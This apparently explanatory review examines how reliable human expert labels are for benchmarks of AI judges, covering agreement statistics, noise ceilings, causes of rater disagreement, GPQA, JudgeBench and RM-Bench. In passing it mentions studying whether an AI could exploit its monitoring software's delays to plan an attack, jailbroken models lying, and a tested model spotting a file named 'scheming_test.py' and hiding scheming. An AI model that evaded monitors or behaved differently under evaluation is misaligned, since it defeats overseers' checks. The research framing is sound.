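With agreement that low, a builder should check that the judgements differ from random ones. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this for a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, which is also called TASTE but is unrelated to the benchmark of safety research proposals. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared pictures that four image models had made from the same brief. The comparisons covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 briefs for each. The researchers turned each designer's comparisons into a ranking of the four pictures.

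One test uses Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four pictures make six pairs, so if two designers order four pairs the same way and two differently, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Random rankings average zero. The average tau between designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the picture correctly showed the text the brief asked for. This means two designers ordered a pair the same way 55 to 61% of the time, which over 80 briefs is too much agreement to be chance. The researchers computed the same figure for older datasets and got 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for photo-style AI images. Despite their professional training, the designers agreed no more than the film viewers did.

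Another test of agreement is majority strength, the share of the five designers on the winning side of each pair. It averaged between 72 and 77%, depending on the criterion. Five people tossing coins would average 69%, because the winning side always has at least three of the five votes. The researchers' summary table gives the chance value as 62.5%, which is the probability of a three–two split. This error makes the agreement above chance look about twice as large as it is.

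The last test counts cycles. If three people rank the pictures ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although each person is consistent. Five random rankings of four pictures produce a cycle in 21% of cases. The designers' rankings produced one in 6 to 15%, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering and do not fall into camps with different tastes. The evidence for a common ordering is good, but the test could easily miss camps. If there were two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, the majority would always follow the larger one and there would be no cycles.

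The dataset also shows why a benchmark needs a held-out rater, someone whose judgements played no part in setting the gold label. Zhu and colleagues take the average majority strength, 74%, as the accuracy of a single designer, and report that the small preference model they trained, at 61%, falls well short of it. But each designer's own vote counted towards the majority, and by this measure five raters tossing coins would be 69% accurate. If we instead compare each designer with the majority of the other four, counting ties as half, the published vote splits imply an accuracy of about 60%, so the model was roughly as accurate as a single designer.

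### From agreement to accuracy

Builders care about agreement mainly as evidence of accuracy, which they cannot observe. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) works from one to the other, and the simplest case needs only school algebra. Suppose that two raters judge preference pairs, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

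a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Baig and colleagues measured agreement of 53%, 68% and 77% at successive stages of building their benchmark. Under the formula, these correspond to accuracies of about 62%, 80% and 87%. Even agreement of 53%, which is close to chance, is what one would expect from two people who are each right five times in eight.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − p. Raters who are wrong 87% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 87% of the time, so we have to assume that the raters are better than chance.

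Suppose a perfect judge takes a test whose labels are 87% accurate. It matches the label whenever the label is right, so it scores 87%. A second human as skilled as the first labeler scores only 77%, because that person's own errors cause further mismatches. Human agreement is therefore not the ceiling for a model, although people often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy and differed from one another. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a case from their work in which the model scored 67% and the humans 57% on F1, a measure of accuracy. This can happen because a model trained on thousands of labels can learn what they have in common, and one person's mistakes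 mostly do not repeat.

The same reasoning corrects a judge's score for bad labels. If the judge is right with probability q, its expected score is

s = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If 87% of the labels are correct, a judge that agrees with 60% of them is correct about 64% of the time, and one that agrees with 80% is correct about 91% of the time.

### When raters differ in skill or err together

If the two raters are not equally good, the formula for agreement becomes

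2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Agreement of 77% then fits two raters who are each right 87% of the time, but it also fits one who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time. In the second case, a perfect judge would score 95% if the better rater supplied the gold labels and 80% if the weaker one did. The safety-research benchmark takes its gold labels from researchers who felt strongly confident, while its held-out researchers could have any level of confidence, so its gold labels may well be more than 87% accurate.

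A third rater can make it possible to work out how accurate each rater is. If A agrees with B and with C on 77% of pairs, and B agrees with C on 68%, there are three equations for three unknowns. The only solution in which all three raters do better than chance is that A is right 95% of the time and B and C 80%. Statisticians have extended this idea to large crowds. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes methods that estimate the true labels and each rater's reliability together, and a later method, GLAD, that also estimates how difficult each item is.

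Differences in difficulty between pairs can make the formula overestimate accuracy, even when all raters are equally skilled. Suppose that everyone judges half the pairs correctly and guesses on the other half. Raters then agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Their real accuracy is only 75%, which is also what a perfect judge would score against their labels. In general, if equally skilled raters are right at least half the time on every pair, a perfect judge's expected score is between the agreement rate and the formula's result, or between 77% and 87% when agreement is 77%.

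The worst case is a pair that nearly every rater gets wrong. Suppose that in one pair in ten, every rater prefers a polished but hopeless proposal, and that on the rest each rater is right 85% of the time, independently. Agreement is still 77%, but each rater's accuracy is 76.5%, and a perfect judge would also score 76.5%. A judge that preferred the same polished proposals but was otherwise perfect would score 86.5%, ten points more than the perfect judge, and no one could detect the problem from the agreement figures alone.

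### Noise ceilings and averaging

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, the counterpart of agreement is reliability: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items and not from rater error. If errors are independent, the reliability of one rater's scores equals the correlation between two raters. A perfect judge does better than that, because only one of the two lists being compared contains errors. Its correlation with the human scores is the square root of their reliability, and this is the noise ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates it for datasets in which some items have noisier ratings than others. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives it as

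ceiling = √(V / (V + E/n))

where V is the variance of true quality, E is the error variance of a single rating, and n is the number of ratings averaged for each item. If E is three times V, two raters correlate at 0.25 and a perfect judge correlates with one rater at 0.50. With nine ratings per item, the perfect judge reaches 0.87.

The ceiling can be far above what any one person achieves. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored second-language speakers' fluency. Their average had a reliability of 0.98, so the ceiling was 0.99. A single rater correlated with the average at only about 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.80 would beat the typical rater and still be well short of the ceiling. Cooper and colleagues had extra people rate a random part of their dataset of arguments to gauge how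 accurate the ratings were and how much raters agreed. They expect to add harder arguments and more double-checked ratings so that the ceiling stays above the best models.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as more raters are averaged:

R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, R_k, from the reliability of one rater, R₁. *PainterBench* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of how creative a drawing is, where R₁ is 0.39. Averaging two raters would give a reliability of 0.56, four 0.72, eight 0.84 and sixteen 0.91. The first few raters add the most, which is one reason many benchmarks stop at three to five.

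*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of low agreement between individual raters but reliable averages. Untrained members of the public tasted 215 plant-based foods, from burgers to yogurt, and rated how similar each was to the animal product it imitates. Alpha was 0.077, and two tasters put a pair of products in the same order only 54.7% of the time. But every product had at least 100 ratings. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one taster, Spearman–Brown predicts a reliability of 0.81 for the average of 50 tasters. The reported split-half reliability, which measures how well the averages from two halves of a panel match, was 0.825.

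The food data also provide a check on the agreement formula. From 54.7% agreement, the formula predicts that a single taster is right 65.3% of the time. The median taster was right 65.0% of the time when judged against the average of the rest of the panel, which is the closest available measure of the truth. The match is probably closer than we should expect from the formula, since some pairs must be easier than others, but it suggests that the method is roughly accurate when errors are mostly random.

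Thomas and colleagues treat 0.825 as an approximate ceiling for models, and set it beside pairwise accuracies such as the 66.1% that their best model scored on the pairs the tasters had rated. The two are different quantities. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a judge whose correlation with the labels is r puts this share of pairs in the right order:

½ + arcsin(r) / π

If 0.825 is the correlation between two half-panels, the whole panel has a reliability of about 0.90 and a noise ceiling of 0.95, which corresponds to 90% of pairs. If 0.825 is already the whole panel's reliability, the ceiling corresponds to 86% of pairs. Either way, the models have more room to improve than the published ceiling suggests.

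### What averaging leaves in

We can think of a rating as the sum of true quality, a bias that all the raters share, and an individual error. Averaging the ratings of 100 raters divides the variance of the individual errors by 100 but doesn't reduce the shared bias. We can't use reliability to separate that bias from quality, because both are the same for every rater.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found two reliable panels of raters that measured different things. In the SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles on the same scales. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had a reliability of 0.83. If both panels had been measuring coherence with some random error, their averages should have correlated at about 0.8, but the correlation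 was 0.04.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the crowd, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their scores varied with the article but hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, whereas the experts' scores did depend on the system. When Narayanan tested model judges, the largest model's coherence scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' and at 0.03 with the crowd's. A benchmark builder with only the crowd's labels would have concluded that this judge was useless, even though the labels were highly reliable.

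The study does not establish that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, but the figures do not show how much of the rise came from corrected mistakes and how much from deference. Expert benchmarks whose raters confer before settling on a label have the same problem, unless people outside the discussion check the labels.

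### How much 92 pairs can show

Even perfect labels leave the problem of luck. If a judge has true accuracy p and the n pairs are independent, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The safety-research benchmark has 92 pairs. For a judge at 60%, the standard error is 5.1 points, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points and runs from 50 to 70%. Testing many models makes matters worse. If 20 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average.

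The agreement rates that go into the accuracy formula are just as uncertain. Baig and colleagues' 53% agreement rate comes from 370 comparisons, so the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 58%, and the implied accuracy could be anywhere from chance to 70%. Their 77% rate comes from 85 pairs, which gives an implied accuracy between 80% and 93%.

All these intervals are too narrow if the same items appear in more than one pair. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs, so a judge that badly misrates it may get all ten wrong. On average, each pair shares a proposal with at least five others. If the judge's results on two such pairs had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of its score would roughly double, and an interval of ±10 would widen to ±14. The real correlation is unknown and would differ from judge to judge.

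The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on thousands of random resamples of the data and measures how much it varies. To allow for repetition, the analyst has to resample whole proposals or prompts rather than single pairs. Thomas and colleagues give a bootstrap interval of 65.4 to 74.0% for their best model's score on all 935 pairs of foods. That interval is nearly 9 points wide, compared with 6 from the simple formula.

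A score of exactly 60% is significantly different from chance at the 5% level with about 96 independent pairs. That is too few for planning, because a judge whose true accuracy is 60% will score below 60% about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 194 pairs, and a 90% chance requires about 260. Comparing two judges takes far more pairs. Telling 60% from 65% with an 80% chance of success requires nearly 1,500 pairs for each judge, or around 940 if both judge the same pairs and give different verdicts on 30% of them.

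Better labels can make up for a small number of pairs. Label errors pull every judge's score towards 50%, and the number of pairs needed to detect a given judge's skill is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1), where a is the rate at which raters agree. Raising agreement from 53% to 77% therefore cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of about nine. To show that a judge with a true accuracy of 70% is better than chance, a builder would need about 800 pairs with the noisier labels and about 90 with the cleaner ones. This assumes that the labels improved while the questions stayed the same. If the builder raised agreement by dropping the pairs on which experts were unsure, the remaining pairs are probably easier, and a score on them is weaker evidence of how the judge handles the hard cases for which the experts were hired.

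## Studies of why expert raters disagree

Two experts may prefer different answers because one of them skimmed a paragraph or because they want different things from research. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Benchmark builders have to separate them because a short conversation can correct what an expert missed by skimming but probably won't change what either expert wants.

### What safety researchers argued about

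Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations in which pairs of AI safety researchers compared their scores for research proposals. Fable 5, one of the models they were testing, summarised 129 disagreements from the transcripts, drew up a list of causes and assigned each disagreement one main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
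| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Ambiguity over how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and ambiguity about the prompt account for 28% of the cases, and discussion can resolve most of them. One proposal in the set is to study whether an AI system could use side effects of its monitoring software, such as delays, to plan an attack. A rater might mistake this for a plan to speed up the monitor and score the wrong project, but a partner could correct the mistake in a sentence.

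A rater who doesn't know that someone has already run a proposed experiment will give the proposal too much credit for novelty. Discussion with another rater helps only if that rater knows of the earlier work, so matching proposals with specialists is a more reliable remedy. But there is little evidence that matching works. Gong and colleagues found that familiarity with a topic did not predict which raters of management research were accurate. A study of physicians, described below, found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, although the researchers could only guess at the specialties.

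Disagreements about what matters are the hardest to resolve. One pair of researchers disagreed about two proposals on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first researcher preferred a simple check of whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model's behaviour, because it was the natural first step. The second thought this was unoriginal and preferred the other proposal, citing research showing that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Although they understood each other, their rankings hardly changed.

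It is harder to say whether the 23% of disagreements that come from different empirical expectations can be remedied. An experiment would show whether a technique generalises, but people judge proposals in order to decide which experiments to run. Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects keep researchers to their narrower areas of expertise, so they apparently think some of these differences come from gaps in knowledge. About 60% of all the disagreements could be remedied if specialists' forecasts turned out to agree, but only 37% if specialists disagree as much as everyone else.

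With 129 cases, the margin of error on the 23% share is about 7 points either way, so the order of the top three causes is uncertain. The conversations also could not reveal mistakes that both researchers made, because the researchers had nothing to argue about in those cases.

### Taste, missing information and borderline cases

Personal taste plays a larger part in judgements of everyday chat answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of preference pairs in which several annotators judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and noted the causes, often more than one per pair.

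Differences in length were the most common reason for disagreement, at 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other. In one example, two chatbots were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words while the other wrote 53. About a fifth of the disagreements involved prompts with more than one reasonable reading. When two chatbots were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database, one described itself and the other printed a command prompt and waited. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement came from individual preference and that treating it as noise was a mistake. The preference models they trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed.

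Some of this disagreement is predictable. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation between annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Zhang and colleagues had some success with a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which can show when people are likely to disagree.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a medical test set that OpenAI published in 2025. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation and a model's response and decided whether the response met a stated criterion. Physicians judging the same case disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would have disagreed in about 35%.

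Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts, 82%, depended on the particular case. The criterion explained 15.8% and the identity of the physician only 2.4%, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main problem. A separate panel of physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked information or was ambiguously worded. When the only uncertainty was that the medical evidence was unsettled, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty.

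This result is useful for writing hard questions because it suggests that a question can be hard to answer without being hard to judge. Physicians who don't know which treatment is best may still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. But the types of uncertainty were not assigned at random, and the tags accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

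Clear instructions and plenty of time don't guarantee agreement either. For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, from 44 occupations. Professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the average comparison took over an hour. Agreement between two graders still averaged only 70.8%, with half credit given when only one of them declared a tie. Graders choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56% on this measure.

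The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had much less time than the GDPval graders. They had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the study's announcement objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, and the GDPval graders did agree more often. But the graders were judging finished work against a known request, which is probably easier than predicting whether a research project will succeed, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra time would help.

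The closest parallel to judging research proposals comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference whose organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23%) in 2021. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. The physicians' figures are almost identical, so in both cases the experts disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance.

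After the 2021 conference, the organisers showed the senior reviewers of these papers the other committee's reviews and received comments on about half of the papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the reviewer sided with the other committee. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. The 7% figure may be low because such cases were rare or because reviewers dislike admitting mistakes.

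Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects personal opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: one shared by all reviewers of the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper (1.27). After leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variance comes from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers.

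They suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the committee decide how to combine the scores. A benchmark builder could do the same, which would remove disagreements like the one about jailbreaks, but only because the builder had chosen the weights for the raters. A preference model's score would then depend partly on whether its preferences matched the builder's weights.

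### Discussion and conformity

Discussion nearly always makes raters agree more, but it is hard to tell whether it also makes them more accurate. Suppose two raters are each right on 70% of pairs, independently, so they agree on 58%. After discussion, they agree on every pair. If the more assertive rater always prevailed, and assertiveness is unrelated to accuracy, they are still right on 70%. If whoever was right always persuaded the other, they are now right on 91%. Their agreement with each other is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether they improved. Comparing their answers with those of a third rater of the same skill, who took no part in the discussion, can show this, because the third rater would agree with them on 58% of pairs in the first case and 66% in the second.

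Structured elicitation methods are meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the deference. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate privately, discuss their estimates and privately estimate again, and the organisers average the results. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA.

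There is good evidence that discussion can improve accuracy on factual questions. In 2018 Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them agree on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first guesses. The groups worked separately, so a persuasive person with a wrong answer could mislead only four others. These questions also suit discussion well, because someone who remembers a relevant fact can give the others a reason to change their minds.

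In peer review, discussion hardly brought the two NeurIPS 2021 committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews were released and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), who found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

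The safety researchers' results are mixed. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had discussed the same proposals separately, so deference to a partner could not inflate the figures. Overall agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% for judgements the researcher held with strong confidence, but fell from about 52% to about 44% for the rest. Discussion may have helped the researchers mainly by showing them which of their opinions deserved confidence.

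Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the partners' original scores, without discussion, and got 57%. They conclude that discussion adds something averaging doesn't. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. Each of these strong-confidence percentages comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, and the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be due to chance. In one breakdown, a single researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion, and that researcher's agreement with others had risen by only 2 points.

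Raters' confidence may also reflect something other than accuracy. In the 2014 conference data, reviewers' confidence in their reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with an accepted paper's later citations, compared with 0.05 for their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers. If safety researchers do too, a test set that keeps only confident judgements will contain proposals that are unusually easy to understand.

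### When experts are wrong together

A more serious objection to expert labels is that all the experts may be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the ether were. A panel can correct an error only if at least one member suspects it. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method as a way to improve judgements but expect it to be insufficient, because human judgement itself is limited.

Selecting for agreement can make the problem harder to notice. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, a tempting argument misleads every expert on ten, and each expert is independently right 70% of the time on the other 90. One expert's labels would be wrong on 37 pairs. If a builder keeps only the pairs on which four experts agree, about 32 remain, and about 11 of those have the wrong label. The error rate falls only from 37% to 33%. Nearly all the remaining errors are on the ten pairs that mislead every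 expert, so asking a fifth expert would not reveal them.

Such errors may be more common when AI systems write the material. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that designs a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might read the name and avoid scheming during the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so reviewers may not think to look for it.

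Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both chose papers by the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but worthless. They argue that when errors are unavoidable, it is better for them to vary, since a consistent error shuts out the same kind of work every time. Varied errors are also better in gold labels, because a consistent error favours any model that makes the same mistake.

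The best reply is to measure shared error on questions that do have answers. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest using completed research whose results the AI system has not seen, and tasks that are easy for specialists but hard for other people. A builder could describe two methods from a finished study to experts who don't know how it turned out, and have them score, discuss and state their confidence as usual. The builder would then count how often the experts confidently agreed on the method that did worse. A low count would be evidence for the procedure. Some doubt would remain about questions that nobody can check, because experts in those areas may still make mistakes that seeing results would have corrected.

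Carlsmith (2025) argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that empirical research on making AI safe looks much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a reason to trust experts' judgements of the proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, which are all empirical. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed despite poor individual judgement, but they credit later experiments with correcting the errors. They worry that a wrong conclusion about an AI system's safety could lead to the system's release before anyone found the mistake.

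Bowkis and colleagues fear that unreliable AI research would cause false confidence. One reader of their summary replied that it would cause less than they fear and would mostly slow progress, because people already discount work they distrust. Users of a benchmark could discount its labels in the same way, but they would need to know by how much, and they can't learn that from agreement rates.

A more modest defence is that a model judge only has to replace the experts whom a laboratory would otherwise consult. If it agrees with them, including when they are wrong, using it once leaves the laboratory no worse off. This defence is weaker when developers train another model to score well with that judge, because training rewards any answer the judge overrates and can make an occasional shared mistake frequent.

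Even when experts don't share the same errors, they agree least about the work that most needs a good judge. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees judging the same papers chose 29 and 25 to highlight. They had only three in common, compared with about one expected by chance. They agreed more on ordinary acceptances, with 99 papers in common compared with about 46 expected by chance. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as AI systems improve.

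A benchmark builder can keep the pairs that experts disagree on, whose labels may be little better than chance, or drop them and test models on easier pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five. Agreement on proposals for the same prompt rose from 68% to 83%, but only 18 of the 58 pairs were left.

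## Hard questions whose answers can be checked

The builder doesn't have to make this choice when questions have a definite answer. The correct response is the one that matches an expert's answer key, so two responses can be very similar without making the label less certain. The label can depend on opinion only if the key does, and other experts can check the key by answering the question themselves.

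### How GPQA's experts made questions hard

The best-known set of such questions is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted use of the web.

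The leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond*, which the testing company Vals AI maintains, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The task is to choose which of four energy gaps, ranging from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, would let an experimenter tell the states apart. A physicist knows that the shorter a state lasts, the less precisely its energy is defined. The energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the largest gap is wide enough. Someone without training in physics could look up every term and still not know which relation to use.

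The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after leaving out mistakes they identified in retrospect, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The non-experts got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

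A gap between expert and non-expert scores is a better sign of a hard question than a low score alone. If nobody can answer a question, it may be ambiguous or its answer key may be wrong. If other experts independently reach the keyed answer and clever outsiders with a search engine don't, the question probably has a real answer that takes training to find. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of the set, contains the 198 questions that both experts and at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. The original human scores are useless as a baseline for Diamond because they were used to select its questions. The original experts score 100% on it by definition, and new experts would score lower.

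GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the set came out. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%, and listed 26 models above 90%. The top two scores differ by the equivalent of half a question. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

### Turning answer keys into pairs

GPQA tests models on answering questions, whereas *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests them on judging answers. The researchers devised a procedure that turns any set of questions with an answer key into preference pairs. They had GPT-4o answer college examination questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems several times each, and kept only the questions that received both correct and incorrect responses. From these they made 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and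 42 on programming.

Tan and colleagues had one model write both the correct and the incorrect response in each pair, so the two tend to look alike. If a strong model had written the correct response and a weak model the incorrect one, a judge might have recognised the stronger model by its style, or favoured responses that it had written itself. The automatic checkers sometimes failed a correct response because of its formatting, which would have let judges choose by formatting instead of correctness. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model mark the responses too, and discarded those on which it disagreed with the checker.

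GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when instructed to work out its own answer first. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and the best trained scorer matched that score. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored highest at 80.9%.

The scoring rule makes these figures look worse than they are. Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. They compare the results with a chance level of 50%, but a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. Tan and colleagues describe several specially trained judges that scored between 35 and 40% as below random, but these judges may have had some skill. The rule doesn't penalize trained scorers in this way, because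 they score each response by itself. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 40.9% as a judge, and a trained scorer built on it scored 62.3%, but part of that difference comes from the rule.

The newest scores are much higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 350 pairs, with each pair shown in one order. JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict without any reasoning, scored 78.6%. GPT-6 and JEV gave different verdicts on 69 pairs. One of the researchers reviewed these without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, but could not decide on 11. The two judges' scores imply that the benchmark's labels matched JEV's verdicts on nine of the 69. The researcher confirmed at most one of those nine, so some of the labels are probably wrong and GPT-6's true accuracy may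 be slightly above 93%.

### The same content in different styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style of each response. In one example, the correct response is a sentence about Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The incorrect response has "entanglement" in place of "superposition" and is otherwise identical. A preference model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

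The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and programming. For the chat prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct response, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used answer keys and automated code tests to find one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt. Each safety pair contains either a refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal.

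GPT-4o then rewrote the responses so that each had a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons for each prompt. A model's normal accuracy is the share it gets right of the three comparisons in which the styles match. Easy accuracy is its share of the three in which the correct response has the fancier style, and hard accuracy is its share of the three in which the incorrect response does. A model that always chose the fancier response would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

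Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model, was the leading trained scorer in 2024. It got 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, and only 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics. A score so far below chance means style decided many of its choices. One model in the top twenty had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

On a sample of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 scored 91.8% when the styles matched and 90.1% when the incorrect response was more elaborate, so style now has little effect on the best general model. Style still affects trained scorers, and a later Skywork model got only 70.6% of the hard comparisons right.

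The three styles differ somewhat in content. In the chat section, the short versions average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed ones at least 350. A judge might prefer a longer response for its additional information despite the error in it. Even so, superficial features alone seem to help little on either benchmark. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on the similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. The judge scored 50.8% on RM-Bench and 47.5% on JudgeBench, both consistent with guessing.

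### Decision theory questions written by hand

DTBench is the clearest case of a test that specialists wrote from scratch. It has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on the subject, wrote nearly all of the questions, and Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently validated every one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the questions cover situations where an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do.

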